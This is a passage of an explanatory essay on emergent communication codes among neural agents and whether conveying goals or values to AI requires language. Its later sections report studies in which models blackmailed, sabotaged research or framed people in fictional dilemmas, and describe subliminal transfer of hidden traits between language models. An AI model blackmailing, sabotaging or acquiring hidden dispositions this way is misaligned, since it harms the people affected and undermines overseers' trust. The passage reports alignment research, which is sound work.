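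Newcomers can also learn codes that neural networks invented, even when the codes have almost no compositional structure. In Capone's grid game, where the codes had a posdis near zero, new receivers trained on a frozen sender's messages solved 11 to 12% of new three-step rules, compared with 15.8% for the original receivers. When Capone shuffled the messages between episodes, new receivers solved only 0.4%, so they were relying on the messages' content.

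Capone also trained some senders with the receiver's error signal instead of a reward. New receivers of those codes solved 15% of the new rules, compared with 19.1% for the original partners. The senders tended to describe the same rule with similar messages, a regularity that posdis does not measure. In a test with 239 families of rules, Capone could identify the family 42% of the time from the most similar known message, but only 22% from an identical known message. A new receiver may be able to use such similarities even when no single symbol has its own meaning.

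### How relearning changes a language

Learning can also shape the code, which may become more compositional as one learner after another picks it up. Simon Kirby, one of the researchers who introduced topsim, has studied this through iterated learning. Each learner sees some of the messages that the previous learner produced, then has to name every object, including those whose names it hasn't seen. Its answers become the material for the next learner, and the language can improve without anyone intending it to.

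Regular patterns last longer because learners can apply them to objects whose names they have not seen. Take the nine objects with three colours and three shapes, and suppose each learner sees the names of six chosen at random, remembers them perfectly and applies any pattern it finds to the other three. A holistic code has no such pattern, so the learner has to make up the three missing names. Any given name has a 2/3 chance of being seen in each generation, so its chance of passing through ten generations without being reinvented is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

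In a compositional code, the symbol for a colour appears in the names of three objects. A learner fails to see it only if those three objects are the ones left out, which is one of the 84 ways to leave out three objects of nine. The chance that the symbol lasts ten generations is therefore (83/84)¹⁰, or about 89%. Arbitrary names keep changing until learners happen to produce a pattern, which then tends to stay. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* makes the general point that changes persist to the extent that later generations can learn them.

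A language with one word for everything is even easier to pass on, and human learners drift towards it. In a 2008 experiment by Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith, each participant learned an artificial language for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. Capone re-analysed the results and found that the languages shrank from 27 distinct words to between two and five within ten generations. In other chains of learners, the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from what the next learner was taught. Those languages kept 0.59 words per meaning, or about 16 in total.

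Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, conclude from simulations and laboratory experiments that structure comes from a trade-off between learning and communication. Learning favours languages that people can compress into a few rules, communication favours languages that distinguish many meanings, and a compositional language does both.

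### Relearning in neural networks

Li and Bowling trained one sender with 50 receivers in succession. Topsim rose to an average of 0.59 over 1,000 repetitions, while it fell to 0.51 in equally long runs with a single receiver. This difference in structure is modest, and most codes remained far from fully compositional. The codes trained with successive receivers also became easier to teach.

The results with several receivers suggest that part of the benefit came from disruption. Whenever Li and Bowling replaced a lone receiver, success fell to 20%, which is chance with five candidates. Training also gave the sender a small bonus for varying its messages, so when it had little reward to lose, it varied them more and could abandon an old convention. When ten receivers listened at once and were replaced one at a time, success fell only to about 82%, and topsim stayed at about 0.56. Replacing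 all ten together brought topsim back to 0.59.

A larger community is probably not enough to make a code learnable by a new partner. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) notes that in large-scale experiments with neural networks, larger populations had no systematic advantage in generalization or ease of learning.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, followed Kirby's method more closely by replacing both agents. In each generation, a new sender trains briefly on the previous sender's messages, and a new receiver learns by playing with the new sender. The two then play together while both continue to learn, which discourages ambiguous messages because they make the agents lose rounds. Finally, the sender produces a message for every object, and these messages train the next sender.

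Topsim depended strongly on the length of the sender's first training stage. After about 80 generations, it was 0.20 with 100 training steps, 0.94 with 2,000 and 0.84 with 8,000. With too few steps, the new sender learned almost nothing from the old one. Given enough steps, it would copy the old code exactly, including its irregularities. But a network learning an irregular code first produces a more regular version and only later learns the exceptions. If training stops in between, the next generation inherits the more regular version.

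Ren and colleagues also held out some of the 64 objects to test generalization.

| Agents replaced each generation | Accuracy with 8 objects held out | Accuracy with 32 held out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 10% |
| Receiver only | 9% | 12% |
| Sender only | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 56% |

Across runs with different amounts of early training, the correlation between topsim and accuracy on new objects was 0.93. Like similar correlations, this one may be confounded, because the amount of training could have affected both directly. Still, the table shows that repeated relearning greatly improved generalization in a world of 64 objects. Without relearning, Chaabouni and colleagues' agents generalized well only in much larger worlds. Relearning may therefore partly make up for a lack of varied training data.

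The effect depends on the format of the agents' input. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019), agents described how many objects of two kinds were present. Compositional codes came to dominate when the input gave the two numbers separately, and fairly regular codes developed from images. But no compositional code developed when the same information came in a format the experimenters called a "bag".

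### Agents trained separately

Newcomers in these experiments had time to learn, but researchers also study zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents have to work together on the first attempt. They usually test this with cross-play, which pairs a sender from one training run with a receiver from another.

A compositional code is not enough to pass this test. For the nine objects, there are 72 perfectly compositional codes that use two positions and three symbols. The sender can put colour or shape first, and there are six ways to assign symbols to the colours and six to the shapes. If two pairs each invented such a code at random, they would have a 1 in 72 chance of matching. A receiver from one pair would identify the other sender's objects one time in nine on average, which is no better than guessing. Compositionality helps a newcomer learn a code from examples, but the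 newcomer still needs those examples to find out what each symbol means.

Trained agents have done poorly with partners they did not train with. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports results for such pairings, known as cross-play, in two games where agents have to coordinate their movements. Performance was particularly bad when the two agents had learned by different methods. The best method showed some promise, but the paper describes zero-shot communication in language as "incredibly difficult".

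Agents can do better if something in the situation makes one code stand out. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) used messages that took different amounts of effort to send, and some meanings came up more often than others. Separately trained agents can then reach the same conclusion, for instance that the message requiring the least effort should have the most common meaning.

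Another approach is to train agents to agree on a code after they meet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) points out that two fixed codes will match only by chance. In its experiments, random changes to the channel during training improved communication between agents that had never met. Because the channel keeps changing, an agent can't rely on a fixed code and has an incentive to work one out with each partner.

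### Partners that share a human language

*Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that a learned code can carry over to new teammates to some extent, provided it relies on a shared representation such as natural language. Two agents that both know English, for example, already have a great deal in common before they learn the code.

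*Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) built such a representation into the messages. Each symbol was a point in a space where related meanings lie close together, and the agents' training included 100 labelled examples of human communication. The receivers could then interpret some messages they had never seen. This is impossible with ordinary symbols, because an unfamiliar symbol has no relation to the familiar ones.

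Anand and colleagues tested whether their two language models could use a code from their rewritten instructions alone, without access to past rounds. In the game where each letter could have its own block of symbols, the models identified 91% of new objects, so the instructions were enough. A receiver that did not know the code but noticed repeated blocks would have scored 59%.

That game doesn't cleanly test whether a new partner can learn the code, since both sets of instructions developed together. The models also shared conventions from their training. The sender numbered the eight letters in the order its instructions listed them and wrote each number in binary, which is an obvious choice for a model trained on text about computers. The same outside model also rewrote both agents' instructions. Anand and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the structure came from prior knowledge.

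Their harder game is closer to a transmission experiment, because the sender settled on its code, the entangled one based on base-six numbers, before the receiver learned it. In nine of ten runs, the receiver learned only part of the rule and averaged 14% accuracy on new objects, compared with 5% for guessing. In the tenth, it reached 88%. When a different model rewrote the receiver's instructions, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87%.

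The receivers had enough information to identify the rule. Anand and colleagues calculated that there are 5,760 rules of this kind, and that three examples are usually enough to rule out all but one. Yet receivers that saw 13 to 15 correct examples, without an optimizer, scored only 10 to 15%. They had no reason to expect a base-six rule, and the sender sometimes made mistakes.

In an earlier test, Anand and colleagues gave a receiver the sender's rule in words, without examples. Its accuracy rose from 6% to 97%, even though the rule covered only how to write messages and the receiver had to work out how to read them. An entangled code that is hard to learn from examples can therefore be easy to learn from an explanation.

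This gives some support to LaCroix's view that language matters most between partners with little in common, because the explanation was in English. But once the receiver had the explanation, the two models could communicate in a code whose symbols have no separate meanings. A systematic language may therefore be needed to introduce a code but not to use it.

A shared language can also change codes in unhelpful ways. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had two copies of one language model play a referential game with an arbitrary vocabulary. As the agents used the vocabulary, it became more regular in ways that suited the model. Passing it through several generations made it easier for the agents to learn but also strengthened traits not found in human languages. According to Anand and colleagues, many objects ended up with the same message.

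### People as new partners

A person trying to understand messages between machines also did not help invent the code. None of the neural network transmission experiments described here used people as the new receivers, so the evidence about human readers is indirect.

Some of the evidence on whether people can read these codes comes from the researchers who study them. Chaabouni and colleagues found highly entangled codes very hard to analyse and took this as a sign that people can read compositional codes more easily. This is plausible, but a few experts studying a few codes are not a controlled comparison. They also had advantages that ordinary readers lack, such as shuffling symbols to see how the receiver responded.

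In human iterated learning experiments, participants who had to learn 27 arbitrary words passed on fewer and fewer of them, so people would probably struggle with a holistic code for 10,000 objects. Their performance with an entangled code is harder to predict, because it depends on whether they could find the rule or someone could explain it to them.

Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, suggest cross-play between separately trained agents as a cheap substitute for tests with people. A method that fails in cross-play is unlikely to work with people, but success is weaker evidence because the agents usually share a design and learning method. In Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between posdis and learning speed fell from 0.87 to 0.35 when the new receiver processed messages differently from the original receiver. People differ much more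 from both kinds of receiver than the two kinds differ from each other.

Codes that language models write into their instructions are easier to inspect, since a person can read the rule instead of inferring it from messages. But a model doesn't always follow its own rule. One of Anand and colleagues' senders had instructions that spelled out the base-six method and warned it to count its symbols. It still followed the rule for only 92% of objects, so a person who relied on the written rule would be misled about the rest.

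## Whether results about naming objects carry over to conveying goals

Most of the codes described so far name objects. LaCroix's claim is about goals, so results from naming games bear on it only through a longer argument, which he does not set out step by step. One way to reconstruct it uses four premises:

1. To pass on goals robustly, a sender has to get a receiver to understand goals that are new to it.
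2. Understanding new goals requires systematicity.
3. Systematicity requires a compositional code.
4. Only language provides a compositional code.

If all four are true, robust goal transfer requires language. LaCroix's own conclusion is equally strong. He writes in a footnote that "value alignment will be impossible without linguistic communication", whatever other abilities turn out to matter.

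### Where the evidence meets the argument

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Robust transfer requires understanding new goals | Traits that pass between language models through unrelated data |
| Understanding new goals requires systematicity | Tests on longer descriptions and new chains of steps |
| Systematicity requires a compositional code | Naming games with held-out objects, rare values and new partners |
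| Only language provides a compositional code | Games in which agents developed compositional codes under pressure |

The premise about new goals nearly follows from the word "robustly", since agents that can handle only a fixed list of practised goals are not robust. But the premise also assumes that agents convey goals in messages the receiver understands, and some traits pass between language models without such messages.

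Systematicity means handling new combinations of familiar parts, so no experiment could refute the second premise for goals that are such combinations. Experiments can only show how far a pair's ability extends. A goal of an entirely new kind, such as keeping the lamp away from children, requires more than systematicity. The premise is still true of such goals if understanding them also depends on combining familiar ideas.

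The link between systematicity and compositional codes is weaker. To be systematic, the sender only needs to follow some rule, and the receiver only needs to be able to reverse it for new messages. Chaabouni and colleagues, and Kharitonov and Baroni, found that receivers can do this with some highly entangled codes. The premise that systematicity requires a compositional code therefore fails in easy cases, where agents have plenty of examples, every part is common and the partners learned together. It could still hold for rare parts and new partners, for which compositional codes had an advantage. All these results fit the weaker premise that systematicity requires a code whose rule the receiver can find, but with that premise the argument no longer shows that conveying goals requires a language.

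Whether the last premise is true depends on what "language" means. If it means natural language, the premise is false, because Kottur and colleagues got a compositional code in the Task and Talk game from networks that had never been trained on human language. If it means any compositional medium, the premise is true by definition.

### A goal with five parts

Suppose a robot's goals have five parts: an action, an object, a place, a deadline and a person to report to. Each part has 20 options, so there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible goals. A message has five positions with 20 possible symbols in each, so there are exactly as many possible messages as goals.

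If the code is compositional and a new listener knows which position stands for which part, 20 well-chosen examples are enough. The first example uses the first option for every part, the second uses the second option, and so on. Each example teaches five symbols, so together they teach all 100, and the listener can then understand the other 3,199,980 goals. A listener that knows each part has its own position, but not which one, needs one more example, which could combine the action from the first example with the object from the second, the place from the third, and so on. The listener can tell which part each position stands for by checking which earlier message had the same symbol in that position. With random examples, a listener would need about 100 to have an even chance of seeing every option.

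With a lookup table, learning one example doesn't help with any other, so the listener needs all 3.2 million. At one example per second, this would take 37 days instead of 20 seconds.

An entangled code can fall almost anywhere between these extremes, or even below them. Number the options and the symbols from 0 to 19. Let $g_1, \dots, g_5$ be the parts of the goal and $G$ their sum, and let $m_1, \dots, m_5$ be the symbols and $M$ their sum. One such code, with the rule for reading it, is

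$$m_j = (g_j + 2G) \bmod 20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_j = (m_j - 2M) \bmod 20$$

For the goal (3, 7, 12, 0, 5), $G$ is 27. The sender adds 54 to each number and keeps the remainder after division by 20, which gives the message (17, 1, 6, 14, 19). A symbol on its own reveals only whether the number for its part is odd or even.

If a listener expects a code of weighted sums and knows the numbering but not the weights, it needs just six examples to learn the code. The goal (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) reveals any constants in the rule, and five goals that each change a different 0 to a 1 reveal the weights.

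The 20 well-chosen examples would mislead a listener that expects each symbol to stand for one part. Each of those goals has the same number in all five parts, so the code looks perfectly compositional. The listener would read the message (17, 1, 6, 14, 19) as (7, 11, 6, 14, 9) and get every part wrong. Of all 3.2 million goals, it would get only one in 80 completely right.

Real networks also have biases, though nobody chose them for this purpose. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers failed to find the rule behind a similar code, but a language model in one of Anand and colleagues' tests could use its partner's code once it had read the rule in English. The number of examples a listener needs therefore depends as much on its biases, or on what it has been told, as on the code.

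### Agents that tell each other where to go

For a sender, describing a goal with a fixed set of parts is like naming an object. The receiver's job is different because it has to act on the message, usually over many steps.

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) describes an early game of this kind. Agents move around a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each has a private goal consisting of an action (go somewhere, look somewhere or do nothing), a location and the agent that should perform the action. For example, one agent might need another to go to the red landmark, but the other can't see that goal. Each agent also has its own randomly rotated frame of reference, so agents can't simply send coordinates. At every step, an agent can utter one of 20 symbols for a small penalty, or stay silent.

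The agents developed separate symbols for landmark colours, actions and other agents, so a typical message amounted to "go to, red, blue agent". Their average reward in testing was −0.39, compared with −0.92 for agents that could not communicate. Those agents headed for the middle of the landmarks. The symbol for "go to" usually came first, since the listener could set off for the middle before it heard which landmark to choose. If there was only one landmark or one type of action, the agents developed no symbol for it.

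Part of this structure came from a penalty on large vocabularies. The agents earned more for using symbols that were already popular. If all the agents together had uttered $n$ symbols so far and $n_k$ of them were symbol $k$, the reward for uttering symbol $k$ again was the logarithm of

$$p(c_k) = \frac{n_k}{\alpha + n - 1}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how readily the agents can introduce new symbols. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 past utterances, a symbol used 300 times earns about −1.2, and one used three times earns about −5.8. This favours reuse. Three agents, three actions and three landmarks make 27 combinations, which would take 27 symbols if each had its own but only nine if each part does.

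When Mordatch and Abbeel limited agents to a smaller vocabulary instead, training got stuck with several concepts sharing a symbol. The softer penalty let agents use many symbols early in training and drop most of them later. This fits Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that agents need spare messages while they learn.

The game shows that agents can learn to send each other goals with several parts, but it provides little evidence about whether they need a compositional code to do so. The penalty pushed the agents towards a compositional code, and Mordatch and Abbeel did not compare that code with others for the same goals. They also did not report a test on held-out goals. All the agents ran the same network with the same weights, so none had to understand an agent trained separately. The agents also received an extra reward for correctly guessing each other's goals, so part of their training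 was itself a reconstruction game.

In other runs, the agents could see each other but could not use symbols. An agent whose goal was to get another to a landmark looked at the landmark, and the other agent went there. If agents couldn't see where others were looking, the sender went to the landmark to lead the way. If the receiver could neither see nor hear the sender, the sender pushed it to the landmark.

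Pushing the receiver to the landmark doesn't convey a goal. Pointing does, and it probably works for new places too, just as a thermostat's dial can be set to new temperatures. It is less clear how a sender could convey a deadline with a glance.

### Later games with instructions

In *Zero-Shot Generalization using Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Emergent Protocols*, Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2021) tested new goals. Only the speaker received the instruction, such as "push a red circle", which it described in an invented code to a listener on a four-by-four grid. The grid held the target and two other objects that shared its colour, shape or both. Each instruction combined a verb, colour, size, weight and shape, with 192 possible combinations. The listener received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

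Some pairs also got two extra rewards. One rewarded the speaker if a separate network could work out the instruction from its message, and the other favoured messages that changed what the listener did. With both rewards, the code reached a topsim of about 0.9. One test used instructions involving a red square, which had never appeared in the training instructions. Another tested "pull twice" after the agents had practised only "push", "push twice" and "pull".

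| New instruction | Success with ordinary training | Success with extra rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a red square | 73.4% | 80.2% |
| Push a red square | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| Pull a red square | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| Pull a red square twice | 65.3% | 69.8% |

The extra rewards made the code more compositional and raised success by 5 to 7 percentage points. But one of the rewards also encouraged the listener to pay attention to messages, which could explain some of the gain. Even with a highly compositional code, the listener failed on 20 to 30% of new instructions, while pairs with less structured codes completed about two-thirds of them. This is further evidence that conveying new goals doesn't require a fully compositional code. The designers had also divided some of the task in advance by giving the message one symbol for each part of the instruction and the listener separate modules for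 pushing and pulling.

Messages can also steer a receiver without giving it a goal. In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), a guide used an invented code to help a learner with navigation tasks, and the guide's messages correlated strongly with the learner's actions. A learner that follows directions at every turn can reach a destination without knowing what it is.

A more recent game raises doubts about robustness. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) compared a new speaker-listener design with a baseline in a rescue task. The new design averaged a score of 0.65 for survivors saved, and the baseline averaged 0.34. With one obstacle, the scores were 0.39 and 0.32, so most of the advantage disappeared.

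### Passing on a preference through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pick up traits from each other through data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model, which is not given the instruction about cats, trains on the remaining answers. When the experimenter then asks the student for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" much more often than before.

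The lists the student trains on contain no message about cats and no symbol for them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how little structure the numbers need to transfer the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws at those frequencies. Each number was therefore independent of the question and of the other numbers. Students trained on these lists still acquired 40 to 92% of the usual preference in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, another family. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so in some models the order matters too.

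Subliminal learning works much better if teacher and student start as the same model. Tang and colleagues compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded every control's, and the typical increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
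|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both respects | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore helps a lot but is not necessary. The medians understate the difference because they exclude the many mismatched students that did not clearly acquire the preference. Within the OLMo family, the gap was smaller, with a median of 9.6 points for identical models and 2.5 for models with different starting weights and training text.

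Tang and colleagues also tried training the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. Using the same model as teacher and student then gave no consistent advantage. But these probabilities included those of animal names, and the effect shrank sharply when the experimenters excluded the names from training, so the training signal was less separate from the trait than in the first method.

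*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to its internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction. This would explain why related models do best, since the same adjustment should affect both similarly. The study found the effect only with low-rank training, which adjusts the model's weights in a limited number of directions. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights freely. But Tang and colleagues still found it in one Pythia model under full training, so low-rank training isn't always necessary.

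The preference can also depend heavily on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. In testing, it mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time with the same instruction, but 0.9% of the time when the instruction called it Qwen.

Subliminal learning shows that a model can acquire a disposition from another without language or any compositional code. This need not contradict LaCroix's claim, because he accepts that simple channels can align simple values, and most of the traits in these experiments were preferences for one animal, tree or colour. Subliminal learning also depends on the models being related, which fits his view that agents with much in common need less language. The channel is also slow. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists for each preference, and a new preference requires new lists and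 another round of training. In the five-part example, by contrast, the whole code can be learned from 20 examples, and each new goal then takes one message.

### Teaching reasons and teaching cases

Developers also use ordinary text to pass values on to a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested the models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

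| Training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice conversations, the person had the dilemma and the model only had to give thoughtful advice. These conversations resembled the test less than the other data did, but training on them achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, where training on dilemmas like those in the test had not helped.

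The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered more than their topic. A model finally rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. They conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

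Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that explanations can also determine which values a model learns when its training examples fit several. The researchers had models read documents about the standards they should follow, then trained them on the same examples. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had read. This supports LaCroix's objection to learning values from behaviour alone, that many different values can explain the same actions.

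Neither study compares language with another medium, though, because the examples were in ordinary language too. The studies support the weaker claim that explanations are highly valuable. Even the most efficient of these methods also used far more text than a single message: three million tokens, which would fill about 25 novels.

Some of the effect could have come from subliminal learning, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice and then trained on it. It wrote under special instructions, which the experimenters removed before training, just as the teacher's instruction to love cats is removed in subliminal learning experiments. The large effect of rewriting suggests that the content mattered, but the same model did the rewriting, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

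### Understanding a goal and adopting it

Goal transfer requires the receiver to pursue the goal as well as understand it. Naming games test only understanding, and the games with instructions use rewards to ensure that the listener pursues the goal. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents all shared one reward, and Hazra and colleagues' listener earned its reward for doing what the speaker's instruction required. A listener in either game has the single lasting objective of earning the reward, and it uses the message only to work out how. A taxi driver can likewise take a passenger to the airport without wanting anyone to go there. If the fare no longer depended on the destination, the driver could understand the request perfectly and ignore it.

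For some purposes this is enough. The owner of a warehouse robot may not care whether it has a lasting desire for the lamp to be on shelf 12, as long as it follows instructions. But then the value that matters is the robot's willingness to follow them, and that has to come from somewhere other than the code.

With language models, researchers can partly separate recalling a value from having it. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. In their experiments, models that recalled more of the document tended to answer open questions about values better and to blackmail less. They took this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of the content. But these models had also read different amounts of text, and reading more could have improved recall and the other results separately. Further reinforcement learning improved factual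 recall but not answers to the open questions, which suggests that the two need not improve together.

The models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. Like the student that liked wolves mainly when it was called ChatGPT, these models seem to have attached some values to a character rather than adopted them in every context.

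In subliminal learning, by contrast, the student starts to favour cats as the teacher does, though its training data contains no mention of the teacher's preference. So a model can adopt a disposition, at least a simple preference, without understanding a message about it.

### Conflicting goals and vague values

Mordatch and Abbeel assigned goals so that no agent received conflicting requests during training. When two agents later asked a third to go to different landmarks, it went to an average of the two positions, which satisfied neither request. Many conflicts have no midpoint, such as when one person asks a robot to deliver a lamp and another asks it not to. A person in the robot's position would ask which request matters more. Asking that requires words for priorities and exceptions, which the agents had no reason to invent.

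Results from naming games are even harder to apply when the sender and receiver have conflicting interests, because in those games the two succeed or fail together. LaCroix points out that coordination can survive a reasonable degree of conflict, and cites work on agents with partly opposed interests, but naming games can't show how much conflict a code would survive. The tests in *Teaching Claude Why* come closer to examining this, since a goal in the model's instructions conflicts with ethical norms it was supposed to have learned.

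Vague values are a problem for the games' design. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, every attribute has one correct value from a fixed list. "Be tactful with customers" has no such list, and two reasonable people can disagree about whether a reply was tactful. If an experimenter treated tact as an attribute with 20 levels, choosing those levels would settle most of what the agents need to work out.

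Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they tried selecting good examples with a preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. This worked even worse than selecting examples in which the model behaved well. They believe the preference model was bad at identifying good behaviour in such dilemmas. A naming game never has this difficulty, because the experimenter always knows which object the sender saw.
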